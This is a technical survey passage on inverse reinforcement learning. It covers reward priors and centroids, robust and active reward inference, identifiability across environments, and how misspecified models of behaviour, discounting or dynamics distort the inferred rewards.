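Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior over a cube of rewards makes some policies more probable than others. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in a first room, which has one activity, or move permanently to a second room, which has two. The discount factor is close to 1, so the reward for the move itself hardly matters. The agent moves if the better activity in the second room is worth more than the one in the first.

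If we draw the three rewards independently from the same range, the largest is in the second room two thirds of the time. Of the environment's four deterministic policies, two stay in the first room and two leave it. This distribution gives each policy that stays a probability of 1/6 and each policy that leaves a probability of 1/3.

The same thing happens with noisy agents. Lazzati and Metelli consider a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and two actions, whose rewards can lie between −1 and 1. A policy that takes both actions equally often gets a weight of 2, while one that takes one action a third of the time and the other two thirds gets 1.31. They prove that the imbalance averages out for perfect optimisers if the transition probabilities are random, but an observer usually deals with one particular environment.

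Their solution starts from the formula that splits a reward into the advantage A and the state values V. It limits V(s) to between −C₁ and C₁ and requires every advantage to be at least −C₂, instead of limiting the rewards directly. The new prior is uniform over all reward functions within these limits. A noisy agent's policy fixes A but leaves V free, and the range of V is the same for every policy. Every policy therefore has equal weight, provided C₂ is large enough to allow for its rarest actions.

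With a perfect optimiser, the advantage is 0 for the action the agent takes and between −C₂ and 0 for the others, and this range is again the same for every policy. Converting V and A into rewards stretches volumes by a factor that depends on the policy, so Lazzati and Metelli adjust the limit on V for each policy to cancel this factor. In the example with two rooms, each of the four policies then has a probability of 1/4.

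### Why the average reward has a simple formula

The mean reward function under this prior is the centroid of the feasible set within the chosen limits. We compute it by averaging the reward over all permitted values of V and A. Each V(s) is as likely to be positive as negative, so the V terms average to zero and only the average of A remains. Lazzati and Metelli then rescale the result, which doesn't change how it ranks policies.

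| Behaviour model | Centroid: reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | 1 if the agent takes a in s, 0 if it takes another action there, 1/n if it never visits s |
| Boltzmann-rational | log( π(a \| s) / max π(· \| s) ) |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a \| s) |

Here n is the number of actions. The action the perfect optimiser takes gets 1, and its other actions have an average advantage of −C₂/2, which the rescaling turns into 0. In a state it never visits, every action is equally likely to be the best, so each gets 1/n. The two formulas for noisy agents assume that the agent visits every state.

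Planning with the centroid minimises expected regret under this prior in any target environment, even one with forbidden states, because returns are always linear in the rewards. The observer doesn't need to sample reward functions or know the old environment's transition probabilities.

Nor does estimating the centroid take much data if the agent is a perfect optimiser. The observer only needs to see the agent in each state that it visits. If there are m such states, and each run has at least a probability q of visiting any given one of them, then

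N ≥ log(m/δ) / q

runs are enough to obtain the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ. With m = 100, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 77 runs.

For a soft-optimal agent, the observer must estimate the action probabilities. Let S be the number of states and π_min a lower limit on the probability of any action. Lazzati and Metelli's theorem requires

N ≥ 16 log²(4Sn/δ) / (q ε² π_min)

runs for an error of at most ε in every reward, and about twice as many for a Boltzmann-rational agent. But the lemmas in their proof lead to π_min² in the denominator. For an agent whose rarest action has a probability of 1%, this would mean a hundred times as many runs.

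These bounds limit only the distance between the estimate and the centroid. Even with unlimited data, the true reward function can be far from the centroid.

### When the agent would repeat its old actions

Lazzati and Metelli simulated the method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is. In the target environment, the directions are reversed, so the action "left" moves the agent right. In one simulation, the observed agent took a few steps right and then stopped.

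An agent planning with the centroid mostly repeated the demonstrated actions in the states where the observed agent had taken them. If it started elsewhere, it first went to one of those states. Its policy resembled one designed to match, as closely as possible, how often the observed agent took each action in each state. The main difference was that the centroid treated all visited states alike, even those seldom visited. If an obstacle stood in the way, a sufficiently impatient agent went only to visited states on its own side, while a more patient one went round.

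By contrast, planning with an arbitrary feasible reward function led to behaviour with little connection to the demonstration. But these simulations had no true reward function, so we can't use them to find out whether the observed agent would have replayed its actions after somebody reversed the arrows. If it had wanted to reach a particular cell, it would have pressed the opposite arrow instead.

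Lazzati and Metelli prove that when a perfect optimiser visits every state, the centroid makes its old policy optimal in every new environment, whatever its actions now lead to. Under the same condition, the centroid makes a Boltzmann-rational agent's most frequent action in each state optimal in every new environment.

The example of the driver who goes into town shows why this may be a poor prediction. The centroid corresponds to V(town) = 0, so all the value of the trip comes from the drive itself. If roadworks turn the driver back before town, setting out is still worth 9 more than staying at home under the centroid, so it predicts that the driver will set out 86% of the time, as before. The two reward functions we considered earlier predicted 50% and 71%.

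Averaging the probabilities instead of the rewards gives a different forecast, which, unlike the centroid, depends on the limits set for V(town). If V(town) is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, the forecast is 81%. Widening the range to −20 to 20 lowers the forecast to 73%, and it approaches 50% as the limits widen further.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge a 2017 finding by other researchers that using log π as a reward function can lead to errors in new environments, but they argue that it minimises the average regret if the observer knows nothing more. That is a reason to use log π when acting for the agent without further information, but it doesn't mean the agent is likely to repeat its actions. An agent will repeat them if it acts out of habit or cares about the actions themselves, as the program that ran past the coin seemed to. It won't if it cares about the consequences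 and knows that they have changed.

The fruit example shows that the centroid also leaves out connections between states unless the set of reward functions includes them. If we treat each menu as a state, the agent has never visited {apple, cherry}, so both fruits get a reward of 1/2 and the centroid doesn't favour either. The forecast of 8/11 was possible only because we assumed that an apple is worth the same on every menu. An observer who knows of such a connection should build it into the set before averaging.

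### Between the average and the worst case

A policy with a good average may still do very badly under a few reward functions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method called BROIL that lets the user decide how much this matters. It chooses the policy that maximises

w × (average return) + (1 − w) × (average return in the worst cases)

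where both averages are over the posterior, and the worst cases are, for example, the 5% of reward functions under which the policy does worst. With w = 1, this is the mean-reward policy, and with w = 0, only the worst cases count. Once the observer has drawn a sample of reward functions from the posterior, linear programming finds the best policy. A variant replaces the return by the margin over the demonstrator's return.

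In the fruit example, the apple is better on both aims. It has the higher mean, and its worst 5% of values average 0.24, compared with 0.02 for the cherry. The two aims conflict in an example from Brown and colleagues, where a factory can replace the parts of an ageing machine or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average, but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially once the machine is old.

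They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior, without any demonstrations, and defined the worst cases as the worst 1%. The mean-reward policy never replaced any parts. With w = 0, the policy sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of the machine's four stages and always replaced them in the last. Compared with the mean-reward policy, intermediate values of w gave a slightly lower average return but much better results in the worst cases.

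In a second experiment, a single demonstration on a grid kept to white cells and avoided red ones, but didn't show how bad red was. The mean-reward policy took a short cut across the red cells when it started from a part of the grid the demonstrator hadn't visited. The variant based on the demonstrator's return avoided red cells completely at w = 0 and took short cuts across them as w increased.

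This variant performed better, both on average and in the worst cases, than maximum entropy IRL and the worst-case method LPAL. However, Brown and colleagues measured performance over the same posterior that BROIL optimises, which gave it an advantage. They also stress that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, since it protects only against uncertainty that the posterior contains. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) turned the idea into a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a posterior inferred from preferences between demonstrated runs.

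### What a prior assumes

The main objection to averaging is that the observer may have no basis for the probabilities. In many statistical problems this matters less as the data accumulate and outweigh the prior. Partial identifiability prevents that, because two reward functions that produce the same behaviour have the same likelihood. However long we watch the agent, their relative probability stays what it was in the prior. If we began by thinking that the driver probably enjoys the drive more than the town, another year of ordinary trips wouldn't change our minds.

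A defender of averaging can reply that the worst-case rule needs assumptions too, because the observer has to put limits on the rewards. We can compare how these limits affect both approaches in the fruit example, using a uniform prior within each set of limits to calculate the forecasts and means.

| Assumed limits | Forecast for the apple | Mean rewards: apple, cherry | Probability of taking the apple under the worst-case rule |
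|---|---|---|---|
| Each fruit is worth between 0 and 1 | 8/11 ≈ 0.73 | 0.70, 0.48 | 2/3 |
| No fruit is worth less than 0, and together they are worth at most 1 | 4/5 | 0.42, 0.19 | 3/4 |
| As in the first row, but a cherry may be worth up to 2 | 1/2 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1/2 |

The limits change the answers in the same direction under both approaches. In the last row, the mean rewards are equal, so averaging no longer favours either fruit.

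Both approaches require assumptions, but using a prior requires more. Suppose we keep the limits of 0 and 1 but believe that cherries are popular, so the probability density of c is proportional to c. The forecast for the apple then falls from 8/11 to 4/7, while the worst-case policy stays the same because the feasible set has not changed.

Giving all policies equal weight doesn't settle the question. An observer who believes that the rewards of different activities are independent and have the same range should expect the agent to prefer the room with more to do. Lazzati and Metelli call this a bias because their observer has no such belief. Their own prior gives all policies equal weight only in the environment where the agent was observed. In one of their examples, changing the transition probabilities leaves two possible policies, and for some limits the prior gives one a probability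 of 1/3 and the other 2/3. They say they use this distribution only as a mathematical tool for choosing a policy, and don't claim that the true reward function comes from it. That defence doesn't cover forecasts, which are claims about how likely the agent is to do something.

Stating a prior at least lets others disagree with it. Some methods depend on a prior without stating it. For example, Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a prior with a sharp peak at zero, if the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it.

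An observer can also test the prior if they can observe similar agents. If 100 agents had made the same two choices as ours, the uniform prior would lead us to expect about 73 of them to take the apple from {apple, cherry}. If only 50 did, we would have to change the prior, although all of their choices would be consistent with the feasible set. With records of this kind, an observer can estimate the prior. Without them, it is safer to report forecasts under several plausible priors. In this example, those forecasts range from 1/2 to 4/5.

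## Collecting observations that narrow the set

After two choices, the robust estimate of a − c is 0.25 ± 0.75, so we still can't tell which fruit the agent prefers. We need to offer it a new choice, because watching it repeat the same two wouldn't help. Before making an offer, we can work out which reward functions each possible answer would rule out.

Suppose the agent can have an apple for certain or a cherry with probability 3/4. If it takes the apple, a is at least 3c/4, so

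a − c ≥ −c/4 ≥ −1/4

and the range shrinks to [−0.25, 1]. If it takes the gamble, a is at most 3c/4, so a − c can't be positive and the range is [−0.5, 0]. Half the width of the range is the guarantee, which would be 0.625 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. We can't choose the answer, so a cautious observer judges the offer by the worse of the two. The table does this for several offers. Its last column gives the share of the feasible set that we can be sure of ruling out, measured by volume.

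| Offer | Range of a − c if the agent takes the first option | Range if it takes the second | Worst half-width | Share ruled out, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, or a 50% chance of a cherry | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Apple, or a 60% chance of a cherry | −0.4 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.70 | 4% |
| Apple, or a 75% chance of a cherry | −0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.625 | 11% |
| Apple, or a 90% chance of a cherry | −0.1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 0.55 | 20% |
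| Apple, or a cherry plus a payment worth 0.25 | 0.25 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.25 | 0.375 | 46% |

The target menu offers a cherry for certain, and the gambles become more useful as they get closer to that. The payment is better still because either answer halves the range. Three more offers like it would bring the half-width below 0.05. The banana offer doesn't help if we only want to know a − c, although either answer would rule out more than a third of the feasible set.

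An observer with a prior can also calculate how likely each answer is. Under the uniform prior, the agent refuses the 75% gamble with probability 39/44, or about 89%. A refusal is the less useful answer, but it would still lower the worst-case regret of picking a fruit for the agent from 1/3 to 1/5.

### When the observer designs the environments

Amin and Singh study how much an observer can learn by choosing the environments an agent acts in. Their agent is a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on the state, and the observer sees its complete policy in each environment. No experiment can rule out a constant reward or determine the reward's zero point and units, so they rescale every non-constant reward function to make the worst state worth 0 and the best worth 1. They prove that an observer who can set the transition probabilities freely can find the rewards of all the other states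 to any desired accuracy.

The method begins with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. The agent likes the state it chooses at least as much as the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round eliminates half the candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state. The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. Changing the odds after each choice halves the range of possible values for that state, and again one environment can test every state. With 100 states, 7 environments are enough to find the best state, another 7 find the worst, and 6 more determine every other value to within 0.01. The number of environments needed grows as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε.

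Few observers have this much power, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a limited list of environments. For each environment, the observer finds the answer that would rule out the least volume, and picks the environment where this minimum is largest. This greedy rule works well because an observation never removes more from a smaller set than from a larger one that contains it. If the best strategy is guaranteed to rule out a certain volume with n environments, the greedy rule gets within ε of that volume after at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the starting volume.

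The greedy rule was tested on 10-by-10 grids in which the observer could build walls. One cell was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. To save computation, the rule compared only ten random mazes in each round. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 in some cell's value. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced the largest error to 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had reduced it to 0.97, which the greedy rule had achieved after 16 mazes.

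Under this rule, however, the banana offer would rank above all three gambles in our table. Volume is a sensible measure for an observer who wants to know the whole reward function, as Amin and Singh do, but someone making a single prediction should measure the range of that prediction.

### What makes two environments different enough

Observing a soft-optimal agent in one environment leaves only the state values V unknown, and observing it in a second may determine them up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains Cao and colleagues' condition for this, which is that no change to the reward function, except adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments.

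A case with two rooms, x and y, shows how to check this. In the first environment, button A leaves the agent where it is and button B moves it to the other room. In the second, somebody has exchanged the buttons. Both agents have γ = 0.5. Each room and button gives one equation for the unknown values V₁ and V₂, with these coefficients:

| Room and button | V₁(x) | V₁(y) | V₂(x) | V₂(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
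| x, A | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| y, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| x, B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| y, B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The other side of each equation is λ log(π₂/π₁), which the observer can calculate from the two policies. The last row equals the sum of the first two minus the third, so only three of the four equations are independent. That is the 2n − 1 required for n = 2 states, so the reward is known up to a constant. If nobody had exchanged the buttons, only two equations would be independent, and the second agent would have added no information.

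In general, each action a contributes the rows

( I − γ₁T₁ₐ , −(I − γ₂T₂ₐ) )

where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities of action a in the two environments. "Sufficiently different dynamics" means that the matrix of all these rows has rank 2n − 1. If the agents differ only in patience, the observer can instead subtract the transition matrix of every other action from that of the first and stack the results, which must have rank n − 1. Actions that all lead to the same places give a rank of zero.

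Cao and colleagues show that one environment may be enough, instead of two, if the task ends at a known time with known final rewards, because the agent's behaviour changes as the end approaches while its reward function stays the same. Suppose that the outcome of every action is certain, and that the agent can wait in its starting state and reach any other state from there within d steps. Then a task of d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant, although the observer has to watch many runs.

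Some rewards can't be identified from behaviour in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing more agents can't fully identify the reward if the state includes something that develops independently of everything else, such as the weather. An agent that enjoys every activity more in the sunshine acts just like one that doesn't, so an observer can predict its behaviour without knowing about this enjoyment, as long as nobody can control the weather.

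Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment. If the third environment adds n unknown values and exactly n independent equations, watching an agent there would only determine those new values, so all reward functions that fit the first two agents already give the same prediction for the third. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm that invests under random changes in productivity. The equations from the two observed environments had a rank of 552 instead of the 799 needed to recover the reward, but the researchers still correctly predicted behaviour in a third environment, where the random changes were at least 15 times as large. On a grid with wind, observing four agents that faced different mixes of wind directions was enough to predict behaviour under any other mix.

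In practice the observer estimates the transition probabilities, and small errors can make a matrix look as if it had full rank when it doesn't. Rolland and colleagues' remedy is to require its second smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another rank, to exceed

ε √(2 × number of actions) × max(γ₁, γ₂)

where ε limits the error in each transition matrix. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

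### Choosing environments for the sake of transfer

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues combine these ideas in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their observer has a finite list of environments and can watch a soft-optimal agent in any of them, but demonstrations are hard to obtain. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator to show the robot how to move it. The observer looks for a reward function with the smallest possible worst-case regret across the list, rather than trying to recover the whole reward function.

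They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the observer knows how randomly the agent acts. The estimated weights may be wrong in some direction v, such as too much weight on time and too little on distance. Let I_P(v) measure how strongly behaviour in environment P responds to a small change of the weights in that direction, and let I(v) be the sum of this measure over all the demonstrations so far. The gain from environment P is

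gain(P) = max I_P(v) / I(v)

with the maximum over all directions that the data have begun to reveal. The gain is large if behaviour in P depends heavily on something the observer hardly knows. For that reason, it also limits the regret there: apart from a factor that is the same for every environment, the regret in P is at most gain(P). The observer should therefore watch the agent where the guarantee is currently weakest, which will also improve the guarantee for similar environments.

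Calculating the gain requires an estimate of the weights, so the observer first goes through the whole list. Once this warm-up has produced a reliable estimate, the observer picks the environment with the largest gain and updates the estimate after each demonstration. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret then falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound scales with the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, whereas the bound for taking the environments in turn scales with the length of the list. With 100 environments and 10 such directions, the first bound is ten times smaller. A longer list only lengthens the warm-up. For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce that term.

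In one experiment, the list contained ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The observer collected 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst-case regret in the new environments, multiplied by 100. The first column is for a list whose environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, and the second is for a list in which some were much alike and others unusual.

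| Where the observer watched the agent | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Largest gain, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Where the current estimate should do worst (an earlier method) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment throughout, copying the actions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

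Choosing environments carefully makes little difference if the observer can learn something different from each one. It mattered a great deal on the uneven list, where an observer who took the environments in turn did hardly better than one who copied the agent's actions in a single environment.

In a second experiment, the list consisted of 100 mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. With a warm-up, it took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The proof requires the warm-up, so the version that needed only a fifth as many demonstrations has no guarantee. Villin and colleagues suspect that the theory requires a longer warm-up than necessary.

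The method often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. The agent then wandered evenly among the other cells, which showed that it liked them equally. As with the payment in the fruit example, a good test doesn't have to be a natural situation. But these were small simulations with an exactly soft-optimal agent, and nobody has yet shown similar savings with people.

### Learning only from mistakes

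Sometimes the observer can't choose the situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a program that acts for a person in one task after another. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking the car. To this the person adds unknown preferences that stay the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the best policy only if the proposed one has regret greater than ε.

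The program keeps an ellipsoid of possible preferences and acts on the reward function at its centre. When it makes a mistake, the person's policy must be better than the proposed one under the true preferences, although the proposed policy was at least as good under those at the centre. This comparison rules out half of the ellipsoid. The program then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre. The volume shrinks with every mistake, but the true preferences and a small region around them always survive, so the mistakes must end. With d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, there can be at most

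2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

of them, however many tasks follow and even if an opponent picks the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,064 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an opponent can force a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε), so no method can avoid growth with d. If the program may choose the tasks, log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough, whatever the number of states. It adds known rewards to the states, much as we added a payment to the cherry, and halves the range for every state at once.

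A program that makes few mistakes may still not know the person's preferences. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. The centre is guaranteed to be within ε of the true preferences only when no possible task could surprise the person again. An observer should therefore not take a long run of successes as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

A single run is harder to learn from than a whole policy, since a bad policy may do well once by luck. In another version of the method, the person checks each action and takes over in the state where the program went wrong, which a demonstration from the beginning of the task might never reach. The program collects a batch of these corrections before it cuts the ellipsoid, because one run gives only a noisy estimate of how good the person's policy is.

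### Are hard cases more informative?

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models, though without collecting new observations. They trained small models (135 to 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, using a known classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer that reward from 20,000 pairs of texts, each pairing a text from before the training with one from after it. The inferred reward function should score the later text higher. Standard methods treat all pairs alike, but the new method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a wider gap between the two texts' scores in these pairs. A separate part of the reward function learns only from the failures.

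The table shows results for the largest model. AUC is the probability that the inferred reward function scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The last column is the distance between the inferred and true rewards after adjusting for scale and zero point.

| Method (maximum entropy version) | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs treated alike | 0.885 | 0.709 |
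| Extra weight on failures, found with true toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures, found from the scores alone | 0.922 | 0.822 |

Both versions that put extra weight on failures classified texts better than the standard method. But the version that found failures without labels was further from the true reward than the standard method, although the paper's text reports that it came closest. Only the version with access to the true labels, which are additional information, came closer.

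In a test on 10,000 online comments, only the failure-aware method was right about 1,001 and only the standard method was right about 457, so the failure-aware method was 5.4 percentage points more accurate. When the researchers retrained a model with each reward, about 6% of its output was toxic with the failure-aware method's reward, 9% with the standard method's and 4% with the original. These results support giving hard cases more attention, at least for one task and small models. But they don't isolate the effect of that attention, because the failure-aware method also added a part to the reward function.

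Patel and colleagues also prove that their method shrinks the feasible set, but it does so by imposing wider gaps than the data require. In the fruit example, requiring the apple to beat the coin toss by at least 0.2 would shrink the range of a − c from [−0.5, 1] to [−0.3, 1] without any new observation. But an agent with the values (0.55, 0.2, 1) would also have made both choices, and its true difference of −0.45 lies outside the new range.

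## When the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong

Suppose an agent with values (0.42, 0.2, 1) carelessly takes the apple instead of a coin toss for a cherry. The apple is worth 0.42 to it and the toss is worth 0.5, so a perfect optimiser with these values would have chosen the toss. We would exclude the agent's true values because they fail the test a ≥ c/2. The true difference a − c is −0.58, which lies outside the range [−0.5, 1]. The robust estimate of 0.25 is therefore wrong by 0.83, which exceeds the maximum error of 0.75 that we guaranteed.

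All our guarantees for new environments assume that the feasible set contains the true reward function. If the behaviour model is false, the set may exclude it. The worst-case error is then a maximum over wrong reward functions only, and a posterior limited to the set assigns the true one zero probability. More data may not help, since each new observation can narrow the set around the wrong values. The guarantee of maximum causal entropy still holds, but it applies only to the observed environment.

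### Separating goals from ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without assuming any behaviour model. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the agent's policy π exactly and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, since the planner might ignore R and always produce π. Three simple pairs fit any policy without randomness:

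| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the actions in π, 0 for all others | Rational |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the actions in π, 0 for all others | Anti-rational, always doing what it likes least |
| Follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Without goals |

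We can reverse any other explanation in the same way. If −p is the planner that treats a reward function R as p would treat −R, then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. In the fruit example, an agent that values the fruits at (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and maximises makes the same choices as one that values them at (−0.9, −0.2, −0.3) and minimises. Our limits of 0 and 1 exclude the negative values, but the agent's choices gave us no reason to set those limits.

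We can tell some of these pairs apart by watching what the agent does after somebody swaps the two rooms off the corridor. A rational agent that wants to be in room x changes direction, while one that merely repeats its old actions does not. But the reversed pair makes the same prediction as the original in every environment, so no experiment can separate them. This does no harm to our forecasts, but if we had to pick a fruit for the agent, believing the reversed values would make us choose the cherry over the apple, and the agent would lose 0.6.

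*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay by one of the paper's authors, compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use either theory, because both predict the same observations. Explanations of behaviour can also predict all the same observations, but an AI system may act very differently depending on which one it uses. A reader of the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. A helpful system should make coffee if the person likes it, but should help them cut down if they would rather not drink it and can't wake up otherwise.

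### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Their argument has three steps:

1. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a few extra lines, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
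2. We can build each pair in the table from the policy with a few extra lines. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A realistic account of a person's goals and mistakes contains much more information. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

They conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the useless pairs. It also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which needs only two extra minus signs.

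The third step is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. One objection is that if a person's behaviour really comes from goals and habits of thought, the shortest description of that behaviour might include them, which would make the realistic pair nearly as simple as the others. Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that somebody could invent a language in which the realistic pair is a single symbol, so they restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages. Even if the third step is wrong, the realistic pair would only be about as simple as the useless ones, so simplicity would not favour it.

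Another objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can learn them from behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will be sufficient. As an alternative, according to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data as well, in a separate step from the reward function, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

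### Which mistakes are harmless

Most observers assume a behaviour model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes in the three standard models are harmless. They use two criteria, both applied to the observed environment: whether the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Observer's model | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
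|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often | Only a wrong noise level β |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong λ, and others that are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong λ |

For instance, an agent might take its best action 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the rest at random. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would correctly identify the best action but wrongly conclude that all the others are equally bad.

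Mistaking a soft-optimal agent for a Boltzmann-rational one can be worse. Suppose one door leads to a room with one activity worth 1, and another leads to a room with two activities worth 0.9 each. With λ = 1 and no discounting, a soft-optimal agent values the second room at 0.9 + ln 2 ≈ 1.59, because it offers a choice of activities, and picks that door 64% of the time. The observer would wrongly infer that the best activity is behind the second door.

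Assuming the wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant. This doesn't change their ranking, but it can cause errors in forecasts that combine inferred rewards with known ones. The soft-optimal agent with λ = 0.1 takes the apple over the banana 88% of the time. An observer who assumes λ = 0.2 infers a reward difference of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and still forecasts 88% for the same menu. If we add a bonus of 0.1 to the banana, this observer forecasts 82% for the apple, but the correct figure is 73%.

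### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between two reward functions, from 0 when they rank policies identically to 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the observer has any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The theorems for both errors cover all three standard models, and the discounting theorem requires only that the agent's actions affect its next state.

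The reason is potential shaping. Suppose that for our driver, with γ = 0.9, a film is worth 1,000 and the drive into town costs 891. Driving to the cinema is then worth

−891 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 9

compared with 0 for staying at home. An observer who knows what the film is worth but assumes γ = 0.91 infers that the drive is worth 9 − 910 = −901. The two errors cancel as long as the observer goes on using 0.91, so forecasts for ordinary days stay correct. But if somebody plans with the inferred reward and the true discount factor, driving is worth −901 + 900 = −1, and the plan is to stay at home.

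Large rewards can hide errors in the dynamics in the same way. A coin toss that pays 1,000 for heads and costs 1,000 for tails has an expected value of 0 if the coin is fair, but 20 if the probability of heads is 51%.

These theorems describe the worst case. If the film were worth 10 instead of 1,000, assuming γ = 0.91 would change the inferred value of the drive by only 0.1. Large errors require large rewards that almost cancel, so an observer who can rule those out faces much less risk. Skalse and Abate also report experiments by Chan and colleagues showing that wrong behaviour models can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

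Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards, small errors in the observed policy itself can reverse the inferred ranking. Any limited sample will contain such errors. The proof relies on agents that hardly care what happens. For example, if an agent takes the apple 50.1% of the time and we estimate 49.9%, we get its preference backwards. An observer can avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's preferences have some minimum strength.

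### Agents whose preferences change with time

All three standard models assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Research on people and animals suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes them better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 a step later, and the benefits are worth 30 a step after that. With k = 1, joining and exercising is worth

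−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it seems better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has joined, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and the agent would rather go home. Only exponential discounting never leads to such reversals.

So the observer also has to know how the agent deals with its changing preferences. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it joins and exercises. A naïve agent doesn't foresee the change, so it joins and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it doesn't join.

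An observer who assumes exponential discounting would misread two of these agents. The naïve one pays for a membership and doesn't use it, which this observer can explain only by supposing that the agent enjoys paying. The sophisticated one looks like an impatient optimiser with γ below 0.59, who would never want to exercise. But if the gym offered a contract that forced members to exercise, the sophisticated agent would sign it and the impatient optimiser would not.

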